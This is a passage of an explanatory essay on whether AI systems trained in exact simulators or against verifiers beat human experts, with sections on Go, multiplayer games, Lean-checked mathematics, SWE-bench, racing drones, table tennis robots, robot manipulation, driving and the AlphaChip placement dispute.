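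In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played a match against KataGo, a leading open-source program. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he received a two-stone handicap because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. The *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026), a Chinese newspaper, put the handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. Kwon (2026) reported in the Korean daily *Segye Ilbo* that he won the third by 11.5. The match gives an idea of how far ahead the programs are, and Shin's win under these conditions does not reverse the results of 2016 and 2017.

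### Beating a superhuman Go program

A program can also beat KataGo without a handicap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to defeat KataGo. It trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, using that copy's network to predict its replies. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, at about the level of a top-100 European professional.

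The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then capturing the ring. Human experts can learn this method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training games, which its developer had already done. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The first two worked well against the original attack, but all three failed against newly trained attacks. Search in the table is the number of search steps the defender took per move. KataGo's play is superhuman from about 64 steps.

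| Defence | New attack | Search steps | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added attack positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added attack positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added attack positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
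| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker's win rate against the nine-round defender fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched 4,096 steps. But that attacker had used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defender. KataGo's creator, David Wu, still lists circular groups among the weaknesses of Go programs in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

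An inaccurate simulator can't explain KataGo's losses, because KataGo trained with the correct rules. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy does at least as well on average against any opponent as it does against a perfect one. KataGo's losses show that it is far from perfect play in some positions, even though it beats every person who plays normally. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely sees the positions that would expose their shared mistakes. So a program that trains with an exact simulator but on a narrow range of positions can be superhuman against ordinary opponents and still lose to an expert who knows its weaknesses.

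### Partners, rivals and long games

The guarantee for perfect play does not hold when a player has to cooperate. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints so that the team can play its cards in order. Programs that learn with copies of themselves can invent private meanings for the hints. In 2020 a team led by Hengyuan Hu found that a leading program averaged about 24 points out of 25 with its copies, but about 2.5 with partners trained separately by the same method. Sokota and colleagues have since set new records for teams of two to five players, but a record set by a team of programs does not establish that any of them would be a good partner for a person.

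Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and may betray them, raises the same problem. An agent that learned a version without negotiation entirely from self-play developed a style that did not fit with agents that had learned from human games. In 2022 researchers at Meta penalised self-play strategies that strayed too far from human habits. In a tournament with 62 people, also without negotiation, two of the resulting agents averaged more points than any person who had played more than two games. Cicero, Meta's program for the full game, negotiated in English. In an online league, it came in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game, and its average score was more than double that of the human players, a strong but not superhuman result.

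A defender of the strong version of the simulator claim could fairly argue that the simulators for Hanabi and Diplomacy were never exact. The code reproduced the rules, but the other players were also part of the environment, and copies of the program imitated people badly. This argument does not cover every game with several players, since Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker after practising only against itself. Poker players mostly don't need to agree on anything, so it matters less how closely the practice opponents resemble real ones.

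NetHack needs a different explanation because it is a single-player game. It is a dungeon game with public source code, and experienced players win it regularly. In a 2021 competition, entrants could run the actual game as often as their computers allowed, but no program came close to winning, and hand-written bots did much better than those trained by reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that a beginner at NetHack dies early in nearly every game and gets no signal about how to win. In self-play, a beginner always faces another beginner, so somebody wins and the program has something to learn from. The competition is now five years old, so its results don't measure present systems, but they show that being able to practice on the exact game was not enough for the methods of the time.

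### Mathematics

Mathematics also has no other players, and it has hardly any reality gap because its verifiers are exact. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted, so a nearly correct proof gets no credit. Proof checkers have existed since the late 1960s, half a century before AI could make much use of them.

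The most striking result so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude. He released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, which gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value.

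The Lean community certified the proof a day later. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), specialists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement rather than something similar, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

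Comparing the statements was essential because a proof checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement. People have to judge whether that statement expresses what mathematicians mean, since a badly worded theorem can still have a valid proof. For a famous problem like this one, experts had settled the wording in advance.

The checker also does little to help people understand the proof. Rubinstein is writing a readable account with the help of several AI models, and his 265-page draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others that it does not yet prove outright. Without a checker, though, it can take a long time to settle even whether a proof is correct. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the same day, and that readers using AI reported problems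 with it within hours.

Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the proof is the joint work of an expert and a model. OpenAI's release on October 6, 2026 involved far less human help. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. The company posted 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Torres gives the total as 377 results, which is still fewer than one in ten of the problems attempted. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People have to read the arguments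 in the rest, which is slow at this volume.

These results fit the idea that exact feedback helps AI outperform humans, but the feedback comes from a verifier rather than a simulator. The model's many failures do little harm because a checker can automatically reject wrong formal proofs. OpenAI's papers without proof code also show that an AI system can produce new mathematics without a formal check on each result.

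### Programming

A computer can run a program exactly as its users will, so here too there is hardly any reality gap. But there is no exact definition of a good program. Developers write tests, which check that certain inputs give certain outputs. Tests don't check whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions, and they may miss a bug elsewhere in the program.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, scores AI systems with such tests. According to Epoch AI, it contains 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. A solution passes if it satisfies the automated tests for that fix. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied whether the projects' maintainers would accept the solutions that pass.

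METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the benchmark's problems. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers judged each one as they would a normal contribution, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR told them that the code had passed automated tests and asked them to overlook missing new tests, which the models had not been asked to write.

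Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's solutions, for example, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the automated tests. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

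Some of the rejected solutions had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. The last two failures matter more for the simulator question, because these solutions had passed tests meant to show that the problem was solved. The maintainers' scores also improved about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference largely disappears when the sample includes only the leading model at each date.

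In this sample, METR found that test scores overstated the value of the code by a factor of about two. The study does not show that the models were incapable of better work, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises code after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The code fixes were also small, averaging about 17 changed lines, and the newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. METR did not examine whether training on tests had caused the poor solutions.

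Tests can also reject valid solutions, because developers write them for one particular change, as OpenAI points out in an analysis of coding benchmarks. METR found this to be rare in its sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 solutions, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests, and they found valid work on only one problem.

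## Where have robots trained in simulation beaten human experts, and where not?

Robots are a harder test than games because no simulator copies the physical world exactly. A robot trained in simulation has to apply what it learned to the real world, a step engineers call sim-to-real transfer. Since 2022, robots trained this way have beaten champions at drone racing and professionals at table tennis. Robots still often fail at handling ordinary objects in ways that people find easy.

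### Crossing the reality gap

Engineers have three main ways of making a policy work outside the simulator it learned in, and they often combine them.

System identification means measuring the machine and putting the results into the simulator. For a walking robot, *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) lists motor inertia, joint friction, mass distribution and the delay before a command takes effect. The work is slow, and values that suit one simulator may not suit another, because simulators solve the equations of motion differently. The machine also changes as it wears and warms up.

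Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's settings at random during training. One practice flight might have weak motors and high drag, and the next the reverse. A policy that learns to fly under all these settings should also be able to fly the real drone, if the real values lie within the range. The drawback is that it has to fly more cautiously. The sideways force a drone needs to round a corner is proportional to the square of its speed, so if its motors might be 30% weaker than expected, it has to fly about 16% slower to be safe, unless it can sense how strong they are.

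A residual model corrects the simulator's remaining errors. Engineers run the real machine, record how far it departs from the simulator's predictions, and fit a small model to the differences. The physics still produces most of the prediction, which matters because a purely learned model needs data from every situation in which it will be used. *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis* (Conti, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that purely learned models are unreliable on rare shots and on those an opponent constructs deliberately.

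### Drone racing

In first-person-view drone racing, pilots wear goggles showing live video from the drone and steer it through gates at speeds above 100 km/h. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first system to reach champion level in real races.

The team first trained a policy in simulation, rewarding it for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. They then flew the real drone around the track while a motion-capture system, which tracks objects with external cameras, recorded its position precisely. They used the recordings to build two residual models. One corrected the simulated motion of the drone. The other reproduced the drone's errors in estimating its own position from its camera and motion sensors. These errors looked random, so the second model generated different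 plausible ones on each simulated flight. The team then added both models to the simulator and continued training the policy there.

Swift raced three champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and it recorded the fastest time by half a second. It lost ten races, four by colliding with the opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower.

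Some of Swift's advantage came from hardware rather than training. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots averaged 220, and it could sense its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot. The pilots had faster cameras, which took 120 images a second to Swift's 30. Swift also could have failed if the hall had looked different from when the team collected its data, for example because the lighting had changed.

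A team from Delft University of Technology then won the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League's drone competition in April 2025 (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*). The organisers supplied the drones, built the course, and allowed neither motion capture nor precise measurement of the track. Each drone had a single camera and a motion sensor. The Delft team trained its policy in a simplified simulator and randomised every physical setting, mostly by 40 to 50%.

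The Delft drone beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) calls this the first AI victory over a human pilot in an international race. The drone finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and no person in the tournament finished in under 19. None of the three champions recorded a time against it, and it had no time in the final either. Its heat times are therefore better evidence of its speed than its three wins.

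MonoRace shows that a fairly crude simulator can be enough to beat champions. On the drone's fastest flight, the forces on it differed substantially from the simulator's standard values, sometimes by more than 30%, but the controller kept it stable. Morgenstein and colleagues write that robotics teams have largely given up heavy randomisation because it makes policies too cautious, but at least in this competition, a heavily randomised policy was still faster than the human pilots.

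Average completion times in simulation closely matched the real ones, but crash rates did not, because the simulator left out errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates. One of the fastest policies crashed in two of its seven flights because its accelerations exceeded what the motion sensor could measure. The team fixed this by having the drone rely on a model of its own physics whenever the sensor reached its limit.

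Reliability also decided the next contest. In January 2026 the world champion MinChan Kim raced a drone built by TII Racing, which had just set the fastest lap of any AI entry at 12.032 seconds, ahead of Delft's 12.832. According to the organisers, A2RL, the best-of-nine match was tied at four wins each when the drone hit a gate and could not recover, so Kim won. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, describes Kim waiting for the machine to make a mistake. With the same minimal sensors as in 2025, AI drones and the best pilots were about equally likely to win.

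The clearest margin over a human champion was in a laboratory test. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones to race in groups and tested them against Schaepper, by then five-time Swiss champion, on the track design that Swift had used. In solo time trials over three laps, the fastest drone finished in 16.065 seconds and Schaepper's best time was 17.109. However, a motion-capture system gave the drones their own and their rivals' positions, while Schaepper had only his video. Kaufmann and colleagues had earlier called such comparisons unfair. The result shows how well a policy trained entirely in simulation can fly when given its position, but not whether it would be as fast with onboard sensors alone.

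The group races show how much it matters to simulate the other racers. In simulated four-drone races, policies trained alone collided at the first gate 85% of the time because they all chose the same line. Geles and colleagues instead trained each drone against earlier versions of itself and against drones that learned by other methods, and they modeled the air each drone pushes down onto those below. In five real one-on-one races, the resulting drone always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the course on average before crashing. In four races against three drones, he finished second once, after two of them hit each other.

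As in poker, artificial rivals could stand in for human ones, but they had to be varied. Drones that had trained only with one another almost never collided when racing within their group, but they completed only about 60% of the course when each policy raced copies of itself.

### Table tennis

Sony AI's robot Ace faces opponents who look for its weaknesses. Conti and colleagues argue that this makes accurate simulation more important, because a skilled player will find any kind of shot the simulator gets wrong and keep playing it. Human players exploited KataGo's weaknesses in a similar way, although its simulator was exact.

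Ace, a table tennis robot, learned to play rallies by reinforcement learning in simulation. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* explains that the simulated rallies start from situations recorded in human play. Nine cameras around the table track the ball's position, and three other vision systems measure its spin. The robot receives these measurements about 10 milliseconds later and can adjust its swing a thousand times a second.

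The simulator has to predict how the ball flies, how it bounces off the table and how it leaves the racket. For the flight, Conti and colleagues use

m·a = −½·C_D·ρ·A·‖v‖·v − C_M·ρ·V·(v × ω) + m·g.

Here m, A and V are the ball's mass, cross-sectional area and volume, ρ is the density of air, v is the ball's velocity, a its acceleration, ω its spin and g gravity. The first term on the right is drag, and the second is the Magnus force, which makes a spinning ball curve. Earlier models usually treated the coefficients C_D and C_M as constants, which works at moderate speeds. In professional play the ball can travel at 35 metres a second and spin about 160 times a second, so the team let both coefficients vary with speed and spin.

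The ball buckles when it lands hard, so the team corrected the usual model of the bounce, which assumes that the ball touches the table for an instant at a single point. They added a small neural network to the racket model because the rubber's behaviour is too complicated for a simple formula. They fitted the models to data from 277 games, which included almost 58,000 flights, almost 25,000 bounces and 11,000 shots by the robot.

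The new models cut the median error in predicting where the ball lands by 59%, compared with the standard models from earlier research. Ace already used better models than the standard ones in its first published matches, so its own simulator probably improved by less. The team could also tolerate some errors. Their drag estimates are poor for slow balls, but drag hardly affects a slow ball's path, so an opponent cannot exploit the mistake. They have little data on the fastest shots, but the ball lands before a small error can grow. Both cases fit the exact formula for the performance gap, in which only errors that change the value of the next state count.

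In April 2025, Sony AI's table tennis robot Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost to both professionals it faced, though it won one game against a professional (Sony AI, 2026). Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* defines elite players as competitive players with more than ten years' experience who train about 20 hours a week. Ace had improved by December 2025, when it beat two more elite players and one of two professionals.

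Between February and April 2026, the robot played eight professionals and won at least one match against seven of them. The table gives the results from Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). The world rankings are each player's best on the separate women's and men's lists.

| Opponent | Best ranking | Date in 2026 | Matches won by Ace | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano (woman) | 5 | April 21 | 100% | Yes |
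| Kihara (woman) | 13 | March 25 | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi (woman) | 32 | February 26 | 75% | No |
| Shiomi (woman) | 32 | March 18 | 100% | No |
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | February 17 | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | March 25 | 33% | Yes |
| Okano (man) | 179 | March 18 | 100% | No |
| Igarashi (man) | 211 | March 25 | 50% | Yes |
| Ono (man) | 296 | March 4 | 0% | No |

Ace won most or all of its matches against each of the women, but three of the four men won at least half of their matches against it. Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals in the team event, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, because men with stronger serves or more power could break through its defence. On that estimate, Ace plays like a strong professional but is not yet superhuman. The players were all new to Ace and the matches were best of three games, so they had little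 time to find its weaknesses. Shiomi did worse in her second session than in her first, but Ace may have changed in the three weeks between them.

The better results came after Sony had used match data to correct all three physics models, which fits the idea that simulator fidelity limits performance. But Sony made many other changes in the same period. The main policy network roughly doubled in size, and the network that estimates the value of positions during training grew about eightfold. Ace got stronger motors in two joints and became more than 4 kg lighter. It detected the ball in about 8.5 milliseconds instead of 10. The training shots came from stronger players, and a new reward encouraged the robot to move into position early.

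Sony AI does not report how much each change contributed, but it says the larger networks earned substantially more reward in training, so better learning was still producing gains, as well as better physics. The team also improved Ace's serves, partly by searching for good serves under many slightly randomised ball tosses. Far fewer of the chosen serves then failed on the real robot.

Quick reactions can also make up for an inaccurate simulator. Balls that clip the net are rare and hard to model, but Ace could often return them because it saw the new path and adjusted almost at once. MonoRace's drone-racing policy issued new motor commands 500 times a second, so it could correct a small prediction error before it became a large one. It is therefore unclear how much the victories over people reflect the accuracy of the simulators, since drone racing and table tennis both reward fast reactions,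 and machines have that advantage regardless of the simulator.

### Handling objects

A drone in flight touches nothing, and a table tennis ball touches the racket for about a thousandth of a second, but a robot that packs a box or folds a shirt is in contact with objects most of the time. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that real materials deform under pressure, that friction changes with speed, and that a surface can alternate between sticking and slipping. To run quickly, simulators model contact with a few points and simplified friction, which can produce forces that don't exist in reality and grips that hold in simulation but slip in reality. Most also treat robots and objects as perfectly rigid, so a policy trained in them may fail with a bag or a cable.

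*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* measured how well three simulators predict real-world success in such tasks. It tested five vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on nine tabletop tasks, such as opening things and putting objects in boxes. The team ran 11,800 trials in simulation and 1,115 on a real robot. They also changed the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object itself. The table gives the rank correlation between each simulator's ordering of the five policies and the real ordering.

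| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With only five policies, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so small differences in the table mean little. The larger differences suggest that an engineer relying on SIMPLER could easily pick the wrong policy. The simulators also differed in which changes hurt performance most. On the real robot, new objects hurt it most, and only REALM reproduced this. In VLA-Arena, changes in layout hurt it most.

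The team then gave each policy a little extra training in REALM before testing it there. The average correlation rose to 0.875, so some of the original mismatch had come from the policies' unfamiliarity with the simulator. They warn that with too much extra training, policies start to memorise particular movements and the test no longer shows how well they adapt.

Simulators can be too easy or too hard. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did 9 to 31 percentage points better in simulation than on the real robot. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. In *SimFoundry* (2026), the simulator was too hard for a policy that stacked dishes successfully in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones. Both studies still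 found their simulators useful for comparing policies.

Precise and delicate work is harder to predict in simulation. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates on general handling tasks, but only 0.74 with three precision tasks included. Simulation can still be useful for soft objects. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tested policies for packing soft toys and threading rope at several stages of training. The simulated success rates were sometimes wrong, but they mostly rose and fell with the real ones. For one toy-packing policy, both rates peaked at the same stage and then fell sharply.

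A simulator that can rank a few finished policies may still be unreliable for improving one. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) notes that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn higher simulated scores into better real performance.

The best factory results now look practical but not superhuman. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Failing once in every 25 attempts would be a poor record for an experienced packer. The first Gemini Robotics models learned largely from people operating real robots by remote control, so this kind of progress doesn't depend on simulating contact accurately.

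### Driving

Driving is hard to simulate mainly because of the other people on the road. A simulator can model tyres and brakes well, but Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated people usually follow set patterns with a few basic reactions. A policy can learn to exploit behaviour that real people do not show.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, tries to avoid this by building simulations from recorded drives that its engineers can replay and alter. In February 2026 it also announced a learned world model, based on DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera and laser-scanner data for events its cars almost never encounter, such as a tornado.

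Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles on real roads up to June 2026, according to a company analysis reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). This is a big improvement on ordinary driving, but it doesn't establish that the cars drive better than the best human drivers. It also can't show how much of the improvement came from simulation, because Waymo learns from a great deal of real driving too.

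According to the same article, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while continuing to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Later that month, the company issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

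The freeway incidents seem to have involved misunderstanding what road crews and police officers wanted, rather than losing control of the car. More accurate physics would not have prevented that. A simulator would need to include such situations and have the people in them behave realistically. There is no public evidence that gaps in Waymo's simulator caused the incidents, but one would expect such failures from a system that is good at ordinary traffic and has encountered few situations like these.

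Motor racing has no pedestrians or road works, but full-size driverless race cars were still a few seconds slower than human drivers in September 2026, according to *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* (Maher, 2026). Sony's program had beaten top drivers five years earlier in Gran Turismo, where its training environment exactly matched the one it raced in. The comparison is only suggestive, because the teams that race real cars do not necessarily train their software by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

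### When a cruder simulator works better

Labiosa and Hanna (2025), in *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, found that making a simulator more realistic can make the resulting robot perform worse. They trained pairs of small humanoid robots to play soccer together in a simulator that represents each robot as a rectangle, ignores how it walks, and runs 30 times as fast as a detailed one. The policy only decides where to move and when to kick, and separate software on the real robots handles walking and vision.

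Some realism helped. The team matched the simulated walking speed to that of the real robots and added random variation to what happens when a robot pushes the ball. Without that variation, success in one test on the real robots fell from 90% to 10%. But they also made the simulated robots about four times too big, halved the width of the goal and let the robots kick without the real robots' one-second delay. Restoring the robots' true size lowered success in the same test from 90% to 20%. Across six tests of ten trials each, this change lowered success in five and made no difference in one.

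With realistic settings, each simulated robot learned to play on its own and was rarely in situations where cooperating helped, so the pair never learned to cooperate. Oversized robots can touch the ball from further away, which makes these situations more common. A better policy may well exist in a realistic simulator, but training may not find it, as in NetHack.

Heavy humanoid robots are hard to train even to stand, according to Morgenstein and colleagues, who work on a humanoid called Apollo. A policy starts learning by trying random movements. A light robot stutters, then takes quick little steps, and soon learns to stand. A large one needs much stiffer control of its joints to hold itself up against gravity. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight and its limb length by two, so it needs 16 times the stiffness, but its motors can deliver only about eight times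 the torque. Random movements therefore push the motors to their limits, and the robot learns very little from them. Engineers can make the joints softer in simulation to speed up learning, but the resulting policy transfers badly to the real robot.

Their solution uses two simulators. The hardest part of the learning happens in the first, where Apollo has soft joints and no friction, delay or torque limits. A policy learns to walk there, and a second network learns to predict the robot's next posture. In the second simulator, which the team has checked carefully against the real robot, a new policy learns to reproduce those postures with realistic motors. That policy then runs on the real Apollo without further training. The team gives no figures comparing this route with training in the accurate simulator from the start, so the case for it rests mainly on their explanation.

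## Did AI surpass human engineers at chip placement?

Designing a computer chip includes deciding where its components go. Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. A block can contain hundreds of macros, which are large components such as memory units, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. Engineers can take months to place the macros well. Software then fits the standard cells around them.

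Chip designers, unlike roboticists, have a simulator whose results they treat as the truth, but it is slow. Once the components are in place, design software builds the network that distributes the clock signal (clock-tree synthesis), plans rough paths for the wires (global routing) and works out their exact paths (detailed routing). Only then can it calculate power use, speed and area accurately. To assess speed, engineers check whether signals arrive by their deadlines, looking at how late the most overdue signal is ("worst negative slack") and the total lateness of all late signals ("total negative slack"). Markov (2023) explains in *The False Dawn* that timing is hard to estimate early because it depends on later decisions, such as which wires get the shortest route and which have to take a detour.

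According to *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), chip design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one placement, and reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of examples. Even at 3.7 hours each, the average for one set of smaller circuits, 10,000 evaluations would take a single machine more than four years. AI systems therefore usually train on proxies. The most common one, half-perimeter wire length, estimates a wire's length as the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that encloses the points it must connect. If the rectangle is 3 mm wide and 4 mm high, the estimate is 7 mm. A computer can add up these estimates for a whole block without routing any wires.

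### Google's method

Mirhoseini and colleagues, then at Google, treated macro placement as a game. A policy places the macros one at a time, largest first, on a grid that averages about 30 rows and 30 columns. A quick procedure then treats the wires as springs and lets them pull clusters of standard cells into position. The policy gets no reward until the end, when it receives

reward = −(wire length) − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density.

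Congestion estimates how crowded the wires will be, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The formula omits timing and power, but the team relied on wire length partly because it correlates with both.

The policy first trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks from TPUs, Google's AI chips. This pre-training is meant to carry over to new blocks. The policy then trained for up to six hours on each block it had to place.

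The team claimed that its method produced layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human designers on every key measure. It based this claim on a comparison across five TPU blocks, using results from the full design software or something close to it. The policy's worst lateness was lower than the human designers' on all five blocks, and its area was smaller on four. It used less power and less wire on three blocks each, and its total lateness was lower on only two. The human layouts came from Google's own chip designers, who may have evaluated them with a slightly different version of the software.

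In September 2024, Google named the method AlphaChip, published an addendum to the original paper, and released a pre-trained version. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls AlphaChip's layouts superhuman and says that three generations of TPU use them. The published chart comparing AlphaChip with Google's human designers shows its advantage in wire length, but not how much faster or more efficient the chips became.

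### The dispute

Markov argues that the method is worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Annealing, which dates from the 1980s, starts with a layout and repeatedly changes it, for example by swapping two macros. It keeps most changes that help and, especially early on, some that hurt, so it doesn't get stuck. Markov also objects that the six-hour figure leaves out pre-training. He relies on two evaluations, one by a second team at Google and one by researchers at the University of California, San Diego.

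Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply that Markov was an author of the first evaluation, which Google declined to publish because an internal committee found that the data did not support the conclusions. They also say the San Diego team departed from the method in the original paper by skipping pre-training, using 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, stopping training too early, and testing on older 45- and 12-nanometre technology. They compare this to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go.

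Goldie and colleagues also cite a 2020 study at Google in which engineers ranked layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had produced them. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by human experts and then commercial software. It beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties, but Goldie and colleagues don't give its score against the humans. Google then used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, as well as seven in its Axion processor. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would have no reason to put inferior layouts in chips that cost billions to develop. They also report that *Nature* investigated the criticisms and found little to correct.

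Production use is good evidence that the layouts were competitive, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AlphaChip or whether another program would have done as well.

The San Diego team then repeated its tests with most of these objections in mind. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, whose latest version dates from late 2025, used Google's own pre-trained AlphaChip, 256 collecting programs and twice the recommended number of training rounds. They also added designs in 7-nanometre technology. On the one block that Google has made public, their AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's published reference run, so they seem to have trained it correctly. (Proxy cost is the reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better.)

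Pre-training mattered on a block with 532 macros, where AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch but succeeded when pre-trained. Annealing still found a slightly better layout by AlphaChip's own measure, scoring 0.693 against AlphaChip's 0.707 (lower is better).

The main tests covered three designs in three technologies each. On the two larger designs, human experts beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases, and the experts took less than 12 hours per design. On one of these designs, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing as annealing.

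Both sides have a stake in the result. Goldie and colleagues created AlphaChip, Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and Kahng helped write RePlAce, a program that Goldie and colleagues claimed AlphaChip beat. The main remaining uncertainty is whether AlphaChip, which Google pre-trained on TPU blocks, does better on new TPU blocks than on San Diego's academic designs. Outsiders can't check because Google has not released the blocks. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the original claims. The evidence that AlphaChip surpassed human engineers therefore comes from Google's internal results, while the public tests suggest that it did not.

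### A weak optimiser and a poor proxy

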